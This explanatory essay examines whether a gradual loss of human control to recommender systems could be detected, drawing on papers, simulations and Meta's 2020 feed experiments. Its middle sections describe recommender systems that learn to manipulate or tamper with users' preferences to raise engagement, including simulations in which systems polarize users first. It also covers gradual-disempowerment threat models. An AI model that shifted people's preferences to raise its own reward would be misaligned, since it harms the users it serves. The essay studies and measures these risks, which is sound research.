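# Could a Gradual Loss of Human Control to Recommender Systems Be Detected?

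## What are recommender systems, and what would losing control to them mean?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond to them. Online shops use recommender systems to pick products, and streaming services use them to pick films. A feed algorithm is the recommender system that orders posts on a social media platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks a separate Facebook feed for each of more than 2 billion users. Most users have more posts waiting than they could read in one sitting, so the order largely determines which posts they see.

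Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm, see feed algorithms as an early example of software steering people toward a goal they did not choose. Judging that claim requires knowing how a feed works and defining what "losing control" to one would mean.

### How a feed gets its order

Ranking starts with a pool of candidates. According to Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), Facebook's pool holds posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, except those flagged for breaking the rules. X also searches the whole platform for posts by strangers, according to the description it published alongside its code (X, 2026). The search turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then drop duplicates, old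 posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

The pool may still be large, so Facebook runs a lightweight model that cuts it to about 500 posts. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* gives a figure of about 1,000 for the separate video tab.

For each remaining post, larger models predict what the user would do on seeing it. X predicts fifteen actions. Most are welcome, such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering, but they also include muting or blocking the author and reporting the post. Meta uses more than 100 prediction models on Facebook, which use thousands of signals, such as how many times in the past week the user scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts.

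The system then has to boil these predictions down to one number per post. X's formula is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Unwelcome actions carry negative weights. X's description prints no values for the weights, but invented ones show how much hangs on them. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B is more of a provocation: 4% for a like, 3% for a reply, 0.1% for a report. It scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and goes on top. Now cut the weight of a reply to 2. Post A scores 0.07, post B scores zero, and the order flips, although neither the posts nor the user have changed. Companies adjust these numbers often. In the formula that Twitter, as X then called itself, released in 2023, predicted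 negative feedback had a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

The recommender system sorts posts by score to produce the feed, with some adjustments. X lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, and Facebook avoids long runs of posts from one group before it adds recommended posts and advertisements.

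The system uses what the user does next in later rankings. X's model takes the user's recent likes, replies and shares as its main input, and Meta says its models change frequently as the system learns. So the feed influences the behavior that shapes later feeds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that this loop can reward a system for changing what its users want.

Most of these models predict engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Meta says its goal is to show people what they find valuable, and it trains predictions on surveys that ask users whether a post was "worth your time". But nearly all the predictions it lists as most influential are about clicking, commenting, sharing and watching. Users who dislike the result can hide posts, or press a "Show more" or "Show less" button that temporarily changes scores. They can also open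 a chronological feed (the "Following" tab on Facebook), which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predictive ranking. Researchers can use this feed as a baseline for comparison with the algorithm.

### What changed by 2026

Recommender systems still use the weighted sum, but learned models have replaced much of what engineers once wrote by hand. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning every measure of relevance designed by a person. It now uses a transformer instead, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok-1.

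This makes published code less informative than it sounds. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in January 2026 to release the platform's recommendation code and update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, pointed out in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts, whereas a learned model now controls the selection. Any bias in such a model would be in its numerical parameters, where nobody can find it by reading the code. To learn how the feed affects people, someone has to vary it and observe how they respond.

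Other companies are changing the pipeline itself. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) describes how Snapchat now uses a large language model to fetch candidate videos. *TGR* (2026) describes a plan at the Chinese company Tencent to replace fetching, scoring and reordering with a single model that produces the finished list, although the system's ranking component still scores items one by one.

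Meta's *LIGE-GR* (2026) moves from scoring single items to generating and scoring whole lists. Scoring a whole list lets a system account for how one video affects a user's interest in the next. X's model, by design, scores each post without information about the others. LIGE-GR's measure of success is still engagement, and it raised time spent by 1.14% on Instagram Reels and by 0.72% on Facebook Video.

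### Influence is not yet loss of control

"Loss of control" is only a useful term for feeds if it means something more than influence. A newspaper can change a reader's vote, and a friend can persuade the reader to change it back, but nobody would call either a loss of control.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes power-over from power-to in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a flourishing life. Someone can be under another's power without losing power-to. A good basketball coach has a lot of power over the players, deciding how they train and who plays where, but the players consent and become more capable, so it would be odd to call them disempowered.

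Bales names three conditions that count as disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them. Incapacitation is people's loss of the power to do things. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

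Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power. A feed algorithm doesn't do this, and the company that runs it holds the power. His closest case to feeds is in a footnote, where AI systems steer civilization indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. Bales does not count that as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the people instead of the machine. Being in control, on their definition, means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable, and that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. This takes four things:

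- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing the world, deciding and acting;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- lower-level goals that serve the higher-level ones.

People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. Any question about loss of control must also specify who has lost it and at what level. For example, a driver who has to detour around a blocked road has lost control over the route but not over the journey as a whole.

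Recommender systems, as Chin and colleagues describe them, filter what voters see of the world before they decide. They can also gradually change people's goals, so that someone who watches extreme videos ends up quitting a job and joining an extremist group. That person is still setting and reaching goals, but Chin and colleagues count control as lost if the new goals no longer support the person's higher ones, such as living in a fair and peaceful society.

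This definition works as long as the person's higher goals stay the same. If they drift too, the person's goals become consistent again, and there is no loss of control under the definition. The person's present state of mind would not reveal the change, so an observer would need a record of what the person wanted earlier, or a comparison with similar people who never saw the videos.

The definition is also very wide. It covers a skidding truck and a deadlocked parliament, and the paper accepts that the potential for losing control to AI, in this sense, has existed for a long time. Knowing that someone has lost control of something is therefore much less informative than knowing how high-level the goal is and whether the person can regain control.

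### Gradual disempowerment

The same questions arise for whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI spreads and improves step by step, with no sudden jump in capability and no coordinated grab for power. Humans end up disempowered, which the paper defines as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and the loss could become "effectively irreversible". Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and thought, and that AI could remove this need.

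The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by standard measures. In relative disempowerment, they may be wealthier than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because the usual indicators would all be improving.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss feeds only briefly, mentioning that testing and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive and that human creators cater to the quirks of those algorithms. They worry mainly about systems that no longer need human participation. A feed is an imperfect example of such a system because it still depends on its users. Facebook's ranking, for instance, relies on human likes, comments and viewing time, and would have nothing to learn from if people left.

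### Four things "losing control" could mean

In the weakest sense, losing control to a recommender system means that the algorithm changes what people think or feel. If so, users with the algorithm should answer questions about politics, matters of fact or the other party differently from otherwise similar users without it. Newspapers clearly also change beliefs in this way. A difference in beliefs shows power-over in Bales's sense, but it doesn't show whether anyone is less able to run their own life.

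A more worrying possibility is that people's behavior moves against their considered wishes, meaning what they want on reflection and would still endorse the next day. For example, they watch one more video even though they want to get some sleep. If this is happening, we would expect users to report that the feed shows them things they would rather not see or keeps them longer than they would like. We would also expect a wider gap between wishes and behavior with the ranking than without it, and we would expect users who get an easy way to limit themselves to take it and later be glad they did. Users' reports need careful interpretation, because people also misreport their wishes. Someone who claims to want foreign news but reads celebrity gossip may simply prefer gossip.

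Another question is whether people can undo the change. A user can turn off the algorithm with a couple of taps, but its effects on them may remain. A difference that lasts after the algorithm is gone would be observable, but it proves little by itself, since a person who learned to cook from recommended videos will still be able to cook. Better evidence of lost control would be people trying to go back and failing. The obstacle may be external, since a user who switches to a chronological feed cannot change what their friends have got into the habit of posting.

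Finally, collective outcomes could stop responding to what people want. This reading is the closest to Bales's disenfranchisement and to gradual disempowerment. It predicts that, over the years, laws, products and news coverage will respond more weakly or more slowly to changes in what the public wants. Testing this means observing a society, because individual attitudes are a poor guide to it. If politicians and editors began writing for the ranking instead of for their readers, citizens might hold the same views as before but get less of what they want. Conversely, a feed might change many people's minds while elections and markets continued to reflect their new opinions.

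So evidence about loss of control in one of these senses does not show whether it has occurred in the others. A study that finds no change in beliefs does not show that people spend their time as they wish, let alone that parliaments still respond to them.

### How an experiment measures an effect

People who spend hours on a feed differ from people who do not in age, politics and much else, even before the algorithm affects them. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes up the effect of the feed with the reasons people use it. To avoid this, researchers can run a randomized experiment, in which they randomly assign volunteers to either a changed feed (the treatment group) or the usual one (the control group). With enough volunteers, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the change to the feed.

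Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 American Facebook users and assign half of them to a chronological feed for three months. They study the effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one. People who agree on policy can still have a large gap. Researchers usually measure this gap with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

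If the average gap is 50 degrees in the control group and 48.5 in the treatment group, the difference is 1.5 degrees. Whether that is a lot depends on how much people normally vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 30 degrees and the gaps follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people have gaps between 20 and 80 degrees. The effect is then 1.5 ÷ 30 = 0.05 SD, enough to move the middle person in a line of 100 people, ordered by gap, about two places. Researchers report effects in SDs to compare outcomes measured on different scales.

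A different random sample of people would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions. Here the range runs from a fall of about 4.1 degrees to a rise of about 1.1. Because it includes zero, the researchers would report no statistically significant effect. But it also includes a fall of four degrees, so they could not report that the feed makes no difference.

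Some volunteers will not stick to their assignment. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in the treatment group went straight back to the algorithmic feed. Dropping them from the analysis would bias the comparison, because people who give up on a chronological feed probably differ from people who stay. The 1.5 degrees is an intention-to-treat effect, which means everyone is counted in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they complied. It measures the average effect of assigning people to a new feed. If the assignment did nothing to the 400 who switched back, the average effect on the 600 who stayed was 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or 2.5 degrees.

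## Why might a feed algorithm change the people who use it?

A recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding items the user already likes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that it can do better if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can then more reliably show people items they will click. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. He argues that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to increase its reward, and that the consequences include the resurgence of fascism.

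Zach Freitas-Groff raised this passage for discussion in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) and found the claim surprising. He accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did. He reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click.

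Another objection is that a system can learn Russell's strategy only if something in its development connects a recommendation with clicks that come much later. X's ranking formula, for example, has no term for what a user will want next month, so a post gets no credit for making someone easier to predict later on.

### A ten-round example

Suppose a system shows a user one topic in each of ten rounds. Topic A gets an average of 0.5 clicks a round. Topic B gets an average of 0.4 for the first three rounds it is shown, then 0.7 because the user has come to like it.

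Always A: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks

Always B: (3 × 0.4) + (7 × 0.7) = 6.1 clicks

A short-sighted system picks whatever brings the most reward in the current round. Since 0.5 beats 0.4, it shows A every time, and the user never develops the taste for B. A planning system adds up the reward over the whole sequence and shows B. The usual way to build a planning system is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that bring the most reward over time. Researchers call the resulting rule for what to show in each situation a policy.

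The result depends on how far ahead the system plans and how strong the new taste becomes. Over four rounds, A still gets more clicks in total, 2.0 to B's 1.9, and B overtakes it only in the fifth. If B never rose above 0.54 clicks a round, even a system that plans ahead would show A. Freitas-Groff thinks real tastes change too little to make up for the clicks lost while changing them.

The arithmetic is the same whether topic B is chess or online gambling.

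### How selection can replace planning

Policy B can win even if no system plans ahead. Suppose a short-sighted system has one extra setting, a bonus of 0.15 for unfamiliar topics. It scores B at 0.55 in the first round and shows it. The company then runs an A/B test, randomly assigning 1,000 users to the original system and another 1,000 to the version with the bonus. If the bonus lasts until the taste has formed, the second group averages 1.1 more clicks per person over ten rounds, and chance would typically shift that difference by only about 0.07. The company keeps the bonus, and nobody there needs to know that it increases clicks by changing what people like.

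Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of selection. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the data it later receives. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better, by changing them until they are easier to predict, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Such shifts can be good. For example, a working collision alarm changes its own data because drivers brake when it sounds.

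In their terms, a system has an incentive to cause a shift whenever the shift would raise its score. The incentive is hidden if the system behaves as though it had no such incentive, for instance because training counts only the current step. Changing the training method can then reveal it.

They tested this with a simple game. In each round, a learner (a small program in training) either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect, although it would earn more overall by always cooperating. Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected.

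Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that ran many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. In large populations, cooperation often became the dominant behavior, even though each learner still optimized only for the current round. Learners that happened to keep cooperating had higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

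Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without an outer loop, even though the researchers had set the value of future rewards to zero. Setting a system to ignore future rewards therefore does not guarantee that it will do so.

The researchers also simulated a news site. Its users become more interested in whatever topic the system puts on top, and they visit more or less often depending on how much they like it. Selection among 20 learners produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also moved users' interests faster and further. Some drift was certain because the researchers had built it into the simulated users. Selection increased that drift, but only among systems with an accuracy above about 60%.

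As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed in one copy long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused there. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

Companies also have an outer loop, in which they repeatedly retrain and tune their systems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argue that this could push even short-sighted systems toward manipulative long-term strategies if those are the most profitable. The strength of this push depends on the company's testing. At least one candidate has to behave like policy B, and engineers typically compare far fewer candidates than an automated search does. The test also has to last long enough for the new taste to produce a gain, and the gain has to be large enough to distinguish from chance.

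Large platforms can meet the last two conditions. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), the image-sharing platform Pinterest compared two versions of its related-items ranking for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. The new version's effect on return visits to saved items was larger over seven days than on the same day. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that in a test on 20% of users, the Chinese video company Kuaishou detected a 0.021% rise in weekly retention, the share of users who come back. The company considers a gain of that size highly significant.

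At this scale, noise would not hide even a very small gain from changing tastes. But as Freitas-Groff also points out, the company will choose a rival candidate if that candidate gains more by matching the tastes people already have.

### What companies have disclosed about planning

YouTube is the best-known case. According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), YouTube's earlier algorithm kept recommending videos similar to those a user had already watched, and users eventually got bored. Researchers at Google Brain, then Google's AI research division, responded by building a reinforcement learning system called Reinforce to expand users' tastes and keep them watching for longer. Minmin Chen, one of the researchers, said in a 2019 talk that Reinforce had raised views across the site by nearly 1%, and that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

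That sounds much like policy B. But a YouTube spokesman told the newspaper that reinforcement learning was meant to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias toward popular videos. The 1% rise in views is consistent with either explanation. The company also denied that its algorithm led people to more extreme content, but declined to share the internal tests it cited.

Later systems differ in how far ahead they plan. *RecoMind* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with a policy that plans one step ahead, in a test on 40 million users of a video streaming platform. Reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and views lasting at least ten seconds by 15.81%. These gains are large, but the system plans only within a single session, which leaves little time to reshape anyone's tastes. Kuaishou's system has a much longer horizon because it optimizes the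 lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator, but it increased average watch time by only 0.131%.

Planning over months is difficult because users' returns are infrequent, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this problem. The company identifies actions during a session that predict whether people will come back, and rewards its recommender systems for prompting them. It now uses this method in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. A model trained this way can be optimized for long-term retention without planning months ahead, so the objection that deployed systems optimize only for the next response is weaker in 2026 than when Russell wrote.

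These companies report gains in engagement and retention, which can rise either because a system matches existing tastes better or because it creates new ones. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what users would have wanted without the system's influence, which a simulation lets them know.

### Simulating user tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering in two stages. Tampering is learnable if the system can earn more reward by affecting the user's hidden interests. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. The second definition matters because a system can have an incentive to tamper without ever acting on it.

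In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations to each of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. Whenever users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on field studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

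A Q-learning system trained on these users learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out sources to learn the user's leaning. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side, although these got few clicks. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy for left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and left the centrist alone because tampering had no effect on that user. The strategy also carried over to users who were not in the training set.

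However, a crude comparison policy earned similar rewards by picking sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then staying with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. But it also means that tampering added little reward in this simulation, so a company that rejected it would lose few clicks.

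Sparr's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), extended the idea to designers who deliberately manipulate users. Sparr rewarded simulated systems for polarizing or depolarizing people. He says he is not trying to prove that such tampering is happening now or that current methods make it possible.

### Estimating a preference shift before launch

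An induced preference shift is a change that a recommender system causes in what a user wants. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate these shifts before they launch a new algorithm. The method needs only the lists users saw and the items they picked, which platforms already have.

A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A fixed rule, which the researchers have to assume, turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the recorded picks. To forecast how a new algorithm would change the user's preferences, the researchers use the algorithm to choose a list, predict the user's pick with the network and the rule, add that pick to the history and repeat.

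The method then has to identify which changes are a cause for concern. Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with the user's starting preferences and with the "natural" course of those preferences, which they approximate by simulating a user who receives random recommendations. They consider both baselines fairly safe. They estimate how much the user would have valued the chosen items under each baseline and add these scores to the system's reward. A system therefore receives less reward if it makes people love things they would have disliked before.

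They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew:

| Simulated system | Value of chosen items to the user at the time | Value under starting preferences | Value under "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with the added scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system achieved the highest engagement by moving users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable, which is consistent with Russell's argument. Judged by the standards users started with, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. With the added scores, engagement fell by about 30%, but users stayed much closer to both baselines. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction as the planning system, though less strongly, so a shift can occur without planning.

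These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. When the researchers relied on their learned model instead, it estimated the sum of the planning system's three scores at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the systems correctly, which would be enough to choose between them.

Real users would be harder to model because their preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so a company could check the model's predictions of what people choose but not its estimates of what they want. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a planning system's incentive to change preferences would affect its behavior, which may not happen in every real setting.

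### Which changes are legitimate?

Random recommendations are an odd standard for what is natural. Someone who takes up chess because of a feed has moved away from both of Carroll and colleagues' baselines, but may be happy about it. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that a system needs to know people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their preferences) to do so. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender system would help him by changing this taste and hold him back by continuing to recommend recipes without mushrooms.

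People also care about how they change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system which could predict its effects should ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on manipulation, propose asking users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and later asking whether they approve of any change.

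On this standard, it matters what topic B is. Most people who acquire a taste for gambling from a feed would presumably have said no if asked beforehand. The standard is practical because it requires answers to survey questions and no theory of natural preferences. Its weakness is that meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they admit that a system might change them first and then alter the user's preferences with the user's full consent. Asking only afterwards would miss this. Comparing answers from before and after the user saw the recommendations would at least show that the meta-preferences had changed.

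### Is there evidence from real platforms?

In April 2021, Freitas-Groff posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users include many AI safety researchers. He asked for evidence, preferably empirical, that algorithms change what people want rather than only inform them. A user who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch many more of its videos without any change in tastes.

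One reply cited Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications. These show that Facebook used a planning system, but not that the system changed anyone. Another reply cited the many stories of people who became more extreme after following partisan news. Freitas-Groff answered that these were anecdotes and that the changes could have had other causes.

A commenter suggested training a system on users whose views do not become more predictable when they see extreme content, then checking whether it recommends less of that content. This is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploitation. The commenter guessed that training would select the same system anyway, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks. In that case, a feed could make people more extreme without any incentive to change them, and removing the incentive would not help. Researchers can run this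 experiment in a simulation but not on a live platform, where they cannot prevent people from changing.

A similar argument took place on the same forum under an earlier essay, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), which listed political radicalization and harm to relationships among the side effects of recommender systems. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah went through their sources and was not convinced either that there was a major problem or that there wasn't one. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". They still disagreed with Shah about reinforcement learning. They argued that recommender systems trained this way can carry out complex new sequences of actions, while Shah thought it more accurate to say that they repeat what has worked before. This disagreement may matter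 less than it seems for the problem of changing tastes, since the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues also only copied what had worked.

The evidence for such effects was not much clearer two years later. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) described it as mixed and noted that almost every paper seemed to define the effects differently.

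More simulations would not resolve this. They have shown that several training methods would find a manipulative strategy if users responded in a certain way, but the researchers decide how the simulated users respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing posts polarize people, and Krueger and colleagues assumed that interest in a topic grows each time it appears at the top. If those effects were zero, the algorithm would have nothing to exploit. The result of the ten-round example depended on how far a run of recommendations moves a person's tastes, which is still unknown for real people. Measuring it takes real users and a feed that researchers can change.

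## What happens when the algorithm is switched off?

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let researchers change real users' feeds. Seventeen outside academics worked with the company's researchers on experiments on Facebook and Instagram. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Meta advertised the project to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 joined. Participants let the researchers record their activity and answered up to five surveys.

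Three of the experiments altered the ranking. Each ran from late September to late December, and the researchers measured attitudes after the November election, while the feeds were still altered.

### A chronological feed

Andrew Guess and his coauthors ran the experiment that came closest to switching the algorithm off and published the results as *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). They moved a random group of users to a chronological feed and left a control group on the usual algorithm. The sample included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at Guess's university.

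People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and some of the time they saved went to competitors. Iyer reports that use of TikTok rose by 36% and use of YouTube by 20%. That works out to about one and a half extra minutes a day on TikTok and just under four on YouTube.

Replacing the usual ranking with a plain list also changed which posts people saw. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half.

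In the surveys, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, polarization on policy issues, knowledge of the election and the news, or whether they voted.

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, estimates that the effect on affective polarization was below 0.03 SD in all three ranking experiments. By his figures, affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 SD a year on average, so changing the ranking did not undo more than about one year's growth.

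### No reshared posts

Resharing lets a post travel far beyond the people who follow its author, and critics suspect that inflammatory posts benefit most. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users.

Users without reshares in their feeds saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. The share of their feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups filled most of the gap. They spent only about 5% less time on Facebook each day than the control group. Their daily time was 64% above that of the average American user, compared with 73% above for the control group.

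Again, the attitudes Iyer lists did not change significantly: polarization, trust in the media, confidence in political institutions, belief that the election was legitimate and support for political violence. The one exception was that volunteers without reshares knew less about recent news. But this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users as a whole.

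### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

The third experiment is the best documented. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people become more partisan in "echo chambers", where they hear mostly from their own side. The 23,377 users in the study did not know which group they were in.

Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of each user, and the average leaning of the audience of each page and group. For people in the treatment group, the researchers moved everything from sources on the user's own side lower in the feed, including posts that weren't about politics, because those can also signal which side their author is on. They chose the strongest setting that would not leave some people with a nearly empty feed.

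The average person in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 92 out of 255 in the treatment group. Time on Facebook did not change significantly. The estimated change was a fall of 0.02 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.004.

The figures from all three experiments show how far each change altered the political mix on Facebook:

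| Feed | From like-minded sources | From the opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Switching off the ranking did little to break up echo chambers, because people mostly follow others who agree with them. The chronological feed showed slightly less content from the opposing side than the ranked feed.

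Ranking like-minded sources lower changed the mix much more, but it still had no measurable effect on any of the eight main attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues had registered in advance. These included affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims about the election. For seven of the eight, the estimate was within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.1 SD or more.

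The eighth attitude was how consistently people's votes and opinions of the candidates followed their ideology. The estimated effect was 0.056 SD, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111, and was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. It was also in the opposite of the expected direction, since people who saw less from their own side became, if anything, slightly more consistent partisans.

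Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more for all eight attitudes together. If the SD of the party gap is 30 degrees, as in the example in the first section, that is 3.6 degrees on the feeling thermometer, or more than four years of average growth in American polarization. This limit alone therefore does not rule out an effect that matters. The experiment was much more sensitive for affective polarization, and would probably have detected an effect of only 0.019 SD within the sample.

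An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on different people. Nyhan and colleagues checked subgroups, such as strong conservatives or people with little political knowledge, and found no significant effect in any of 272 combinations of subgroup and outcome.

People partly made up for the change, however. They saw fewer posts from their own side but were more likely to like, share or comment on each one they saw, and less likely to respond to each post from the other side.

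### Did Meta's emergency measures spoil the comparison?

An experiment like this compares a changed feed with the usual one, so its results depend on how the usual feed was ranked at the time. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, partly to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the chronological-feed paper had not reported these changes.

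Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to count views of more than a thousand news outlets. The share of those views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% starting with the election on November 3. The chronological-feed paper had reported that this share was 40.9% lower under the algorithm than in the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of that gap may have come from the emergency changes, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation.

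As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy items for every 59 in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. The gap would then be 22%, roughly half of the published figure. This probably overstates the correction, because almost six weeks of the experiment came before November 3. But Bagchi and colleagues note that election rumors may have surged at that time, in which case the changes reduced untrustworthy items by more than 24%. They also measured untrustworthiness differently from the original paper.

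Other work from the same project supports the idea that the measures had a large effect. According to Iyer, researchers who tracked how posts spread on Facebook found that views of the most widely shared misinformation dropped to almost nothing in the two weeks before the election.

The original paper had warned that its results might have been different with another ranking system. Responding to the criticism, Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, and Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editor of *Science* decided that the paper needed no correction but wanted people to know the context before the next election.

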